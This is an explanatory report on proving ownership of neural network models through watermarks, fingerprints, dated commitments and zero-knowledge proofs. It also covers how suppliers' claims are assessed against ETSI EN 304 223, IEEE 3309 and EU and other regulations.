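In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested three fingerprinting methods that compare two models' outputs, using unusually easy pictures that most competent classifiers label correctly and confidently. For one method, this reduced the measured distance between unrelated dog classifiers from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The distance fell below the copies' average in three of the six comparisons and only came closer to it in the other three, so the evidence is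 weaker than the paper's general conclusion suggests.

Their remedy is to choose a pattern of +1s and −1s in advance, then adjust the test pictures until the owner's model produces it. A suspect model must reproduce this pattern, not merely agree with the owner's model. In their tests, the method identified every copy and rejected every false claim.

Fingerprints that depend on input texts can also make unrelated language models look related if someone chooses the texts to do so. *SELF* reports that a search for suitable input raised the HuRef similarity between the unrelated Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95%. REEF scores for seven models unrelated to Llama2-7B ranged from 0.19 to 0.68, depending on the collection of texts. Even 0.68 is well below the scores REEF reported for most derived models, but it could mislead a judge who doesn't know the normal range. The claimant therefore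 shouldn't choose the texts. SELF avoids the problem by using only the weights.

### A sound verification protocol

The vine-leaf company can combine several precautions:

1. **Derive the mark from a key.** The company feeds a random secret key and its own name into a one-way hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The result selects 100 images from a public collection and gives each a label.
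2. **Publish a commitment before release.** The commitment fixes the company's name, the hash of the model file, the key, and each picture with its label.
3. **Let a neutral expert run the test.** The expert checks the commitment in confidence and confirms that the key produces the pictures and labels.
4. **Test unrelated models too.** The expert sends the same pictures to classifiers that other people trained independently.
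5. **Reveal only part of the secret.** The expert picks 25 of the 100 pictures at random and uses only those on the app and the unrelated models.

Deriving the pictures and labels from a key stops the company altering a picture or picking a label to suit someone else's model. Including the company's name stops a thief presenting the same mark as their own. ETSI also suggests setting the labels with a hash. Liu and colleagues propose that the judge choose the trigger set, but the owner would then have to contact the judge about every model, even if no dispute arose. For a fingerprint, the expert can create the test pictures during the dispute, so the company only needs to commit to its model.

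A simple commitment is

*c* = *H*(secret, *r*)

where *H* is a hash function and *r* is a long random number. Without *r*, someone could guess a likely secret, hash it and compare the result with *c*. To open the commitment, the company reveals the secret and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. It can't later substitute another secret, because finding one with the same hash is practically impossible. If the company publishes a separate commitment for each picture, it can open 25 and keep the others hidden. Adi and colleagues recommend publishing commitments on a time-stamped public board.

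The date prevents a dishonest claimant from studying the app and then making triggers that fool it but none of the unrelated models. The claimant instead has to prepare triggers that work on models it hasn't seen, and those should fool many of the unrelated models as well.

The expert should keep those models private and limit repeat claims. Otherwise, a claimant could use the test results to learn how the models behave and design triggers that do not fool them.

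The expert, rather than the claimant, also has to choose which pictures to reveal. Suppose a dishonest claimant committed to 1,000 pictures with random labels. An innocent ten-class classifier would match about 100 of the labels by chance, and the claimant could reveal 25 of those pictures as a perfect result. If the expert chose 25 pictures at random from an honestly made set, an unrelated classifier would match 15 or more labels only about once in 800 million tries.

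### When dates settle a dispute

Suppose the company publishes its commitment on 3 March and begins selling the classifier on 1 April. The app's makers get a copy in June, add their own mark and publish a commitment on 10 September. The expert finds both marks in the app. Under the rule Shao and colleagues describe, the claim with the later date is invalid, so the company wins.

Now suppose the makers get a copy in April and publish their commitment on 10 May, but the company doesn't publish its own until August. The same rule would favour the makers, even though they stole the model. A dated commitment shows that someone had a secret by that day, but not that they trained the model.

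The company may still win by comparing copies. It can produce a version of the classifier that contains only its own mark, whereas the makers' version contains both marks unless they removed the company's. Yao and colleagues rely on this difference, and ETSI mentions a related check in which the owner shows both a marked and an unmarked version.

This comparison doesn't help if someone steals the classifier before the company marks it. The thief could then also produce a version with only one mark. The company would have to rely on its provenance record, especially dated versions saved during training.

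A formal version of this idea, called proof of learning, lets a judge repeat the recorded training steps. However, Liu and colleagues cite work showing that someone can fake such a record with less computation than the original training took. The proof also covers only the exact model the training produced, so it doesn't connect an altered copy to its source.

Sometimes both claims are true. The cooperative might have permission to fine-tune the classifier and add its own mark. Both marks would then be genuine, and the licence would determine who may sell the result.

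### The hashed watermark of 2025

Yao and colleagues use a 256-bit hash of the key as the mark. The same bits determine which weights will carry it. The method repeats the bits along a layer's weights, keeps the weights paired with a 1 and discards those paired with a 0. After four rounds, about one weight in 16 remains. The method averages these in groups and trains the mark into the averages, much as Uchida's method does.

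A model passes if at least 226 of the 256 bits match and the mark is the correct hash of the key. A random key would pass about once in 10^38 tries. The paper gives a slightly smaller probability, one in 2^128, but that would require 227 matches.

The threshold must be this strict because a forger can keep trying new keys. With the earlier threshold of 52 matches out of 64, a forger who had seen the weights would need only about 4.4 million tries, which an ordinary computer could finish within hours.

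In the forging tests, about 49% of the bits matched for Yao and colleagues' method, compared with 100% for Uchida's. But Yao and colleagues tried only ten random marks against their own method, and random marks should match about half the bits by chance. The case for the method's security depends mainly on the hash function.

The method also kept every bit of the owner's mark readable even after an attacker added another mark at 1,000 times the original strength, compared with 54% for Uchida's method in one of the tests. However, the attacker's mark was fully readable too. Hashing makes it impractical to find a mark in an untouched network, but it doesn't stop a thief from training one in. The owner still needs an early commitment or a copy that contains only the owner's mark.

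The method clearly improves on Uchida's for settling ownership disputes, but the language-model tests covered only two versions of GPT-2, which are small by current standards.

### Proving ownership more than once

Anyone who learns a trigger set can retrain the model to stop responding to it, so Adi and colleagues' basic method needs a judge who will keep the set secret. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) treats handing over the triggers as a security risk in itself. An owner who has 100 trigger pictures and reveals 25 in each dispute can prove ownership four times.

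*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a language model to organise the meaning of its answers in secret patterns, which the owner can detect by asking ordinary questions in a chosen subject. Each answer gives one example of a pattern but doesn't reveal the full set. If the patterns leak, the mark may no longer be safe, a problem the paper leaves to future research.

A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof could avoid revealing the secret at all. Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023), in *ZKROWNN*, built a system for marks that appear in a network's internal values when it processes secret inputs:

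1. A trusted party converts the checking procedure into equations and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. The owner runs the procedure on the suspect model. It feeds in the secret inputs, averages the values in the marked layer, reads the bits and counts the errors.
3. The owner produces a proof that the procedure found the mark.
4. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proof without learning the secret inputs or the mark.

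For the largest example, the proof was 128 bytes and took less than a second to check. Making a proof took at least 11 seconds. The examples were small networks with the mark in the first hidden layer, and marks in deeper layers would take more work.

*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes such a proof as revealing nothing about the model. However, ZKROWNN hides only the owner's secret, and the suspect model is public, so the company would still need a court order to get the app's weights.

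A bigger problem is that Sheybani and colleagues assume the owner follows the procedure honestly. A dishonest claimant could pick any key, read whatever bits it gives and call them the mark, producing a valid proof that would not show ownership. The claimant should also have to prove that the secret matches a commitment published before the suspect model appeared. Adi and colleagues recommend a type of commitment that works efficiently with zero-knowledge proofs.

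The judge also has to trust whoever created the keys, because anyone who kept the secret values from that step could make false proofs. Unrelated models are still needed for comparison, and the owner could provide a separate proof for each one, showing that the same secret doesn't reveal the mark there.

### A formal register or informal evidence

ETSI doubts that model owners will build a dedicated system for settling ownership claims. It compares such a system to a public-key infrastructure, in which trusted authorities vouch for who holds which key, and warns that the system could be very costly. It expects model watermarks to remain an informal way of detecting misuse, like watermarks in images and video, and says ambiguity attacks are not relevant to that use.

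The point about cost is persuasive for an authority that checks identities, stores secrets and tests models, but much less so for a simple register of dates. A notary or an existing public log can date a commitment, as it can the hash of a provenance record. Liu and colleagues consider timestamping a strong assumption because it needs a trusted third party or a blockchain, and they knew of no model with a timestamp. Developers who sign their releases in a public log already get a date for the files, but to date the watermark they would also need to log a commitment to its secret.

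Unrelated models are the main expense, but the expert needs them only if a dispute arises. Training 20 leaf classifiers is affordable, while for a large language model the expert would have to use existing models from other developers.

ETSI's dismissal of ambiguity attacks is harder to accept, because an informal accusation could lead an app store to remove an honest developer's product or scare away the developer's customers. If nobody checks dates or tests unrelated models, the developer has less protection than in court. An informal mark is better used as a reason to seek stronger evidence, such as the weights and development records that mattered in the comic-effect case.

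A register could also do harm if courts treated the first entry as proof of ownership, because a thief might register first. Shao and colleagues note that there are no mature legal rules for the third party that would run these checks. Until there are, a register should certify only that an entry existed on a given date. The vine-leaf company could make such an entry cheaply on the day it finishes training, and hire an expert only if someone disputes its claim.

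## Judging a model or product against current standards

To avoid an ownership dispute, the drone manufacturer can hire an assessor before buying the vine-leaf classifier to check whether the company has protected the model and can show where it came from. The most useful document for this is EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), because it contains requirements that a supplier either meets or doesn't.

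National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any standards that conflicted with it. The British government planned to align its code on AI cybersecurity with the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Companies can still choose whether to follow it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation associated with the standard.

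### Who is responsible

EN 304 223 assigns its provisions to roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model, and a System Operator puts it into service or maintains it. The vine-leaf company is a Developer and also the System Operator of the service it hosts.

The drone manufacturer is a System Operator too. It also becomes a Developer when it quantises the classifier for its own chip, because quantising adapts the model. If it then shares the quantised file, it has to publish a hash of that file, because the vine-leaf company's hash no longer matches.

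### Eight provisions to check

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests evidence for each provision, using four imaginary products. The product closest to the leaf classifier is a fraud detector whose vendor shares its models with clients. These suggestions are optional, so a supplier can offer other, equally good evidence.

| Provision | Verb | What it covers | Evidence that should satisfy an assessor |
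|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | Shall | An audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Automatic logs that connect a release to its data, code and settings |
| 5.2.1-1 | Shall | An inventory of assets and their dependencies | A register of models, parent models, datasets and software that matches what is running |
| 5.2.1-2 | Shall | Tracking, authentication, version control and security of assets | A model registry with access controls, and a demonstration that it rejects an altered file |
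| 5.2.1-4.2 | Shall | Proportionate protection for weights that could be confidential | Encryption, restricted access and alerts for unusual downloads |
| 5.2.2-2 | Shall | Controls against attacks through an interface offered to outsiders | Query limits, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and tests of both |
| 5.2.3-2 | Shall | Reasons for using poorly documented or poorly secured components | A dated document that compares the component with the alternatives |
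| 5.2.4-1.2 | Shall | Hashes of model components shared with others | Published hashes that match the files customers received |
| 5.2.5-4 | Should | Checking whether outputs let users reverse engineer the model or its data | A report on a simulated extraction attack |

The audit trail is meant for data preparation, security audits and incident response, so it may not be enough to prove ownership. EN 304 223 doesn't require developers to have the logs dated by an outside source or to keep them in storage that prevents later changes. ETSI's guide suggests write-once storage, but only for critical systems with compliance requirements. A developer who may need to prove that it made a model first should also deposit a dated hash of the logs.

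The inventory should now include a machine-readable component list, since both main formats for these lists now cover AI. The guide is out of date on this point. It calls component lists for AI an emerging field and says that ordinary software lists don't cover models or datasets.

When a standard asks for "proportionate" protection, the assessor must decide how much is enough. Encryption would be reasonable for weights that took years to develop, but weights that anyone can download have no secrecy to protect.

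The provision on interfaces is similarly open, giving a limit on access as one example of a control but setting no figure. For a language-model platform, the guide suggests a limit of "X requests per minute per user", with the X left unfilled. The guide also quotes an earlier version of the provision, which required "appropriate" controls. The European Standard dropped that word, so assessors should take the wording from the standard itself.

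The rule on undocumented components applies to System Operators and permits such components if the operator can justify them. In one of the guide's examples, the fraud-detection vendor finds a model on a public site that produces fewer false alarms than competing models but has no documentation. The vendor records its comparisons, scans the file for malicious code and introduces the model gradually on low-risk cases. These are sensible security measures, but none establishes whether the uploader had the right to distribute the model. The vendor should also check the licence and look for signs that the model was derived from an undisclosed parent model.

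The guide calls SHA-256 hashes "digital fingerprints", which adds to the confusion over the word "fingerprint". A supplier that says its model is "fingerprinted in line with ETSI guidance" may have published only a hash, which won't match a fine-tuned copy.

Of the eight provisions, only testing for reverse engineering is recommended rather than mandatory. A supplier can therefore meet every mandatory provision without finding out how easily a customer could extract its model. The guide suggests simulating attacks and giving less precise answers. For example, the fraud detector could return a risk level instead of an exact score.

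### Watermarks are optional

EN 304 223 neither requires nor mentions watermarks or fingerprints. A model can therefore meet the standard without either, and even a well-made mark doesn't ensure compliance.

ETSI's guide mentions watermarks only as examples. It suggests marking a language model's output to detect prohibited uses such as phishing, and using watermark verification to help authorities and customers after a serious attack. Both examples accompany provisions that use the verb "should".

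A trigger set may even create extra work, because Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires developers to manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need. ETSI's example is a model that handles several kinds of input in a product that uses only one. A secret response to teapots is arguably another such function, since it doesn't help diagnose leaves. The company should therefore record the trigger set in its risk assessment and explain, at least to the assessor, why it couldn't harm a customer.

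Provision 5.5.1-1, the only one that mentions ownership, applies when a developer transfers a model or its training data to someone else. The developer must involve whoever controls the data and securely dispose of the assets. If the vine-leaf company sold its classifier outright, it should agree in the contract which hashes, logs and commitments it may keep. Otherwise, it could destroy records that either party would need in a later dispute.

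### Assessing conformity

EN 304 223 refers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against its provisions. When EN 304 223 came out, techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development. The reference is informative, so a supplier can meet EN 304 223 without an assessment under TS 104 216. If a supplier claims to have passed one, the buyer should ask which version of TS 104 216 was used and for a finding on each provision.

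A different ETSI committee published TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). Its number is easy to confuse with TS 104 216, but only TS 104 216 has EN 304 223 in its title.

An assessor can also work directly from the provisions and ETSI's guide. Suppose the vine-leaf company offers release 3 of its classifier as a file for drones and as a hosted service. It developed the classifier from an undocumented public image network. In its brochure, the company describes the product as "EN 304 223 compliant", with "an IEEE-certified watermark that cannot be removed".

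The assessor first records the hash of the drone file, so that the findings apply to one exact version. Written policies describe only what the company intends to do, so the assessor follows specific items through its systems. They trace the drone file back to its training run and photographs. They pick a batch of photographs that a botanist relabelled in May and check which releases used it. They also change one byte in a copy of the file and try to load the altered copy.

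| Provision | What the assessor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | The logs connect the file to its code, settings and photographs, including the relabelled batch | Met |
| 5.2.1-1 | The inventory omits the public parent network | Not met |
| 5.2.1-2 | The model registry rejects the altered copy | Met |
| 5.2.1-4.2 | The company encrypts the drone file, but all 40 employees can open an unencrypted backup | Not met |
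| 5.2.2-2 | Each account can send 2,000 photographs a day, and nobody looks for coordinated accounts | Met, with a weakness |
| 5.2.3-2 | The company has no written reasons for using the undocumented parent | Not met |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | The published hash matches the drone file | Met |
| 5.2.5-4 | The company has never tested whether someone could extract the classifier | Recommendation not followed |

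The company fails three mandatory provisions, so it can't call the product compliant. The backup is the most urgent problem because anyone who copies it gets a working classifier. The missing parent would matter in an ownership dispute.

The query limit is harder to judge. A rival with 50 accounts could collect 100,000 answers a day. But the limit slows down a rival with one account, and EN 304 223 sets no minimum, so the assessor passes the limit and records the weakness. If the drone manufacturer is worried about cheap copies of the classifier, it can require monitoring and an extraction test in the contract.

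The company deletes the backup, adds the parent network to its inventory and writes down why it chose that network. Two related provisions require the company to assess the risks of using the network, put controls in place and share the documentation with the service's users. The manufacturer is the System Operator for the drones, so it needs its own justification.

When the assessor returns, the product meets all seven mandatory provisions. The assessor should report that release 3 met those seven provisions on that date, but still can't report that the product complies with EN 304 223, because the assessment covered only eight of the standard's 72 provisions.

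The assessor checks the watermark separately. The company supplies 20 independently trained classifiers, each in a marked and an unmarked version. For each pair, the assessor tosses a coin to decide which version to give to the company's detector. If the detector were guessing, it would get all 20 right only about once in a million tries. A perfect score would therefore show that the detector works on unaltered files, but 20 classifiers are too few to establish a very low false-positive rate. The assessor should then repeat the test after quantising the files, since the drone manufacturer plans to quantise them.

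### What a supplier can claim

The brochure's claims about the watermark need rewriting. IEEE's *Neural Network Traceability (MPAI-NNT)* (IEEE 3309-2026) specifies evaluation methods. A test report can support claims only about the changes that the tester applied.

| Claim | Does an IEEE 3309 test support it? |
|---|---|
| "We tested the watermark under IEEE 3309 for these modifications, with these error rates" | Yes, if the report gives the strength of each modification and the performance of the changed model |
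| "Inserting the watermark changed classification error by 2% on this dataset" | Yes, for that model and dataset, if the supplier says whether the change is relative and in which direction |
| "The watermark is IEEE-certified" | No. A test report gives measurements and isn't a certificate |
| "The watermark cannot be removed" | No. A different modification, or a combination of several, may remove it |
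| "The test never gives a false positive" | No. The supplier can only report how many unmarked models it tested and how many the detector flagged |
| "The watermark proves that we own the model" | No. The supplier also needs dated evidence and a legal right |

The company could truthfully write: "We tested the watermark under IEEE 3309-2026. The detector found it in all 90 marked copies after we pruned half the weights, and again after we reduced them to four bits. It flagged none of 300 unmarked classifiers." It should also report how accurate the changed copies were and calculate the false-positive rate from the 300 unmarked classifiers alone, since the standard method also counts the marked ones.

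A buyer should check what such a statement leaves out. This one doesn't mention fine-tuning or distillation, so it gives no reason to expect the watermark to survive either process.

### European rules on models and their output

The EU's AI Act is law, unlike EN 304 223. It requires developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to document how they trained and tested them. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also provide adequate cybersecurity. Openly licensed models are exempt from the technical documentation duty unless they pose such a risk. A classifier that only diagnoses vine leaves isn't a general-purpose model, but the language model in a farm-advice chatbot might be.

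The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. In its documentation form, developers state which earlier models they modified and provide evidence of their model's authenticity. A hash is enough evidence, so, as with EN 304 223, developers don't need to watermark the model.

Article 50 of the Act separately requires suppliers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. The mark shows that AI made the content but doesn't have to identify who owns the model. A supplier could comply by adding a mark to each picture after the model generates it. If someone stole the weights and ran them without that extra step, the pictures would carry no mark and give the owner no evidence.

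The two purposes can overlap. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip a separate step that marks its outputs, so building the mark into the weights makes it harder to avoid. Even then, if every copy has the same mark, it can't show who leaked a copy.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify how the Act's harmonised rules take effect. A supplier's statement of compliance should therefore refer to the amended Act, and the assessor should take any deadlines from it.

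### International, American and Chinese documents

ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It can help an assessor choose questions, but a claim to be "certified to ISO/IEC 27090" deserves as much suspicion as a claim to comply with ETSI's traceability report. Suppliers are more likely to have a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, which EN 304 223 cites. That certificate covers how an organisation manages information security and isn't evidence that a particular model's watermark works.

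The guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, is voluntary too. EN 304 223 cites a 2022 draft and the 2023 version of NIST's general framework for managing AI risks. It also cites the 2023 edition of a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which NIST updated in 2025. NIST's 2024 guide to secure software development for generative AI, SP 800-218A, is more relevant to traceability. It recommends protecting weights from unauthorised access and keeping provenance data for the components of a release. A developer who follows the guide could use much of the same evidence for EN 304 223.

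China's mandatory rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels in many cases, and hidden labels in a file's metadata that identify the service provider. They also encourage watermarks in the content. These labels apply to a model's output, so a developer who wants to prove that someone copied its weights still needs evidence like that in the comic-effect case.

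In August 2026, India's Department of Telecommunications proposed that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, write guidelines on verifying AI models. The guidelines outlined in *Proposal of new work item on ITU-T X.SG-AMV* (2026) would cover models' provenance, integrity and validation. The department submitted the proposal to the ITU's security study group for a meeting on 7 September. The ITU's public entry predates the meeting and doesn't record a decision. Even if the group accepted the proposal, it would still have to draft and approve the guidelines. A supplier who claimed in December 2026 to follow them would almost certainly be relying on a proposal or an early draft.

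### Should the law require marks in models?

None of these documents requires developers to mark a model's weights or behaviour before release. The best argument for requiring a mark is that developers can't add one to copies other people already have. Many will leave out the mark because they don't expect a dispute, then later find they need it.

A mark could also benefit people other than the owner. If the vine-leaf company discovered a dangerous error in release 3, its records would show which customers bought the classifier, but not which unauthorised apps contain it. A mark that worked through an app's public interface could help the authorities find those apps and warn their users. Component lists can't identify the apps when a supplier omits the model's real parent.

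The extra work is a fairly weak objection to marking models, because a developer can often add a mark during a short round of fine-tuning. Honest developers would do this work while some thieves removed their marks, but many security measures have the same drawback.

Deciding what the law should require is harder. A law could require a "robust" mark, but IEEE 3309 doesn't settle how much fine-tuning the mark has to survive or how many errors are acceptable. If the law required only the mildest tests, developers could comply with marks that a thief could easily remove. Probably nobody could comply with a law that required marks to survive every attack, since no scheme's marks did so in the comparison by Lukas and colleagues.

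Checking the marks would also be difficult. If the authorities published a detector, thieves could keep changing a stolen model until the detector no longer flagged it. If they kept the detectors and keys secret, they would have to protect a collection that, if leaked, could expose every developer's marks at once. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false accusations in a search of a million unrelated models.

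Mandatory trigger sets would put a backdoor into every model, including those used in hospitals and cars. Marks in the weights avoid this, but they wouldn't help the authorities search through apps they can only query.

A mandate would be especially awkward for developers who release their weights openly, because they invite people to fine-tune, merge and compress their models, and these changes can damage a mark. EN 304 223 counts anyone who adapts a model as a Developer, including individuals. If a law used the same definition, a student who fine-tuned an open model and shared the result might have to prove that the original mark had survived, or add another one. After several such additions, a model could contain many marks that interfered with one another.

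Open-weight developers also have less to gain from a mark. A licence that allows redistribution makes most copies legitimate, so there may be no leak to trace. These developers may care most about credit for their work, as in the dispute over Pangu and Qwen. A mark would help if someone hid which model theirs was built from, but comparing its weights with the published ones can often reveal this too. Identifying individual downloaders would require a different mark in each copy, which would end anonymous downloads, and users could no longer check their files against a single published hash.

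EN 304 223 states that some of its provisions suit open-source models less well, and ETSI's guide lists query limits as "not applicable" to its open-access example. A law on marking models would need similar exceptions. But a thief could then present a stolen model as an open one, so the law would also have to set out how a developer proves that it released the model itself.

Requiring records would be easier to justify. A law could require developers to publish a hash of each release, name its parent models, and deposit a dated copy of this information. Small developers could afford this, and an assessor could check the hash within minutes. A false entry about the parents would be harder to detect, but a court would have a specific statement to test against the weights.
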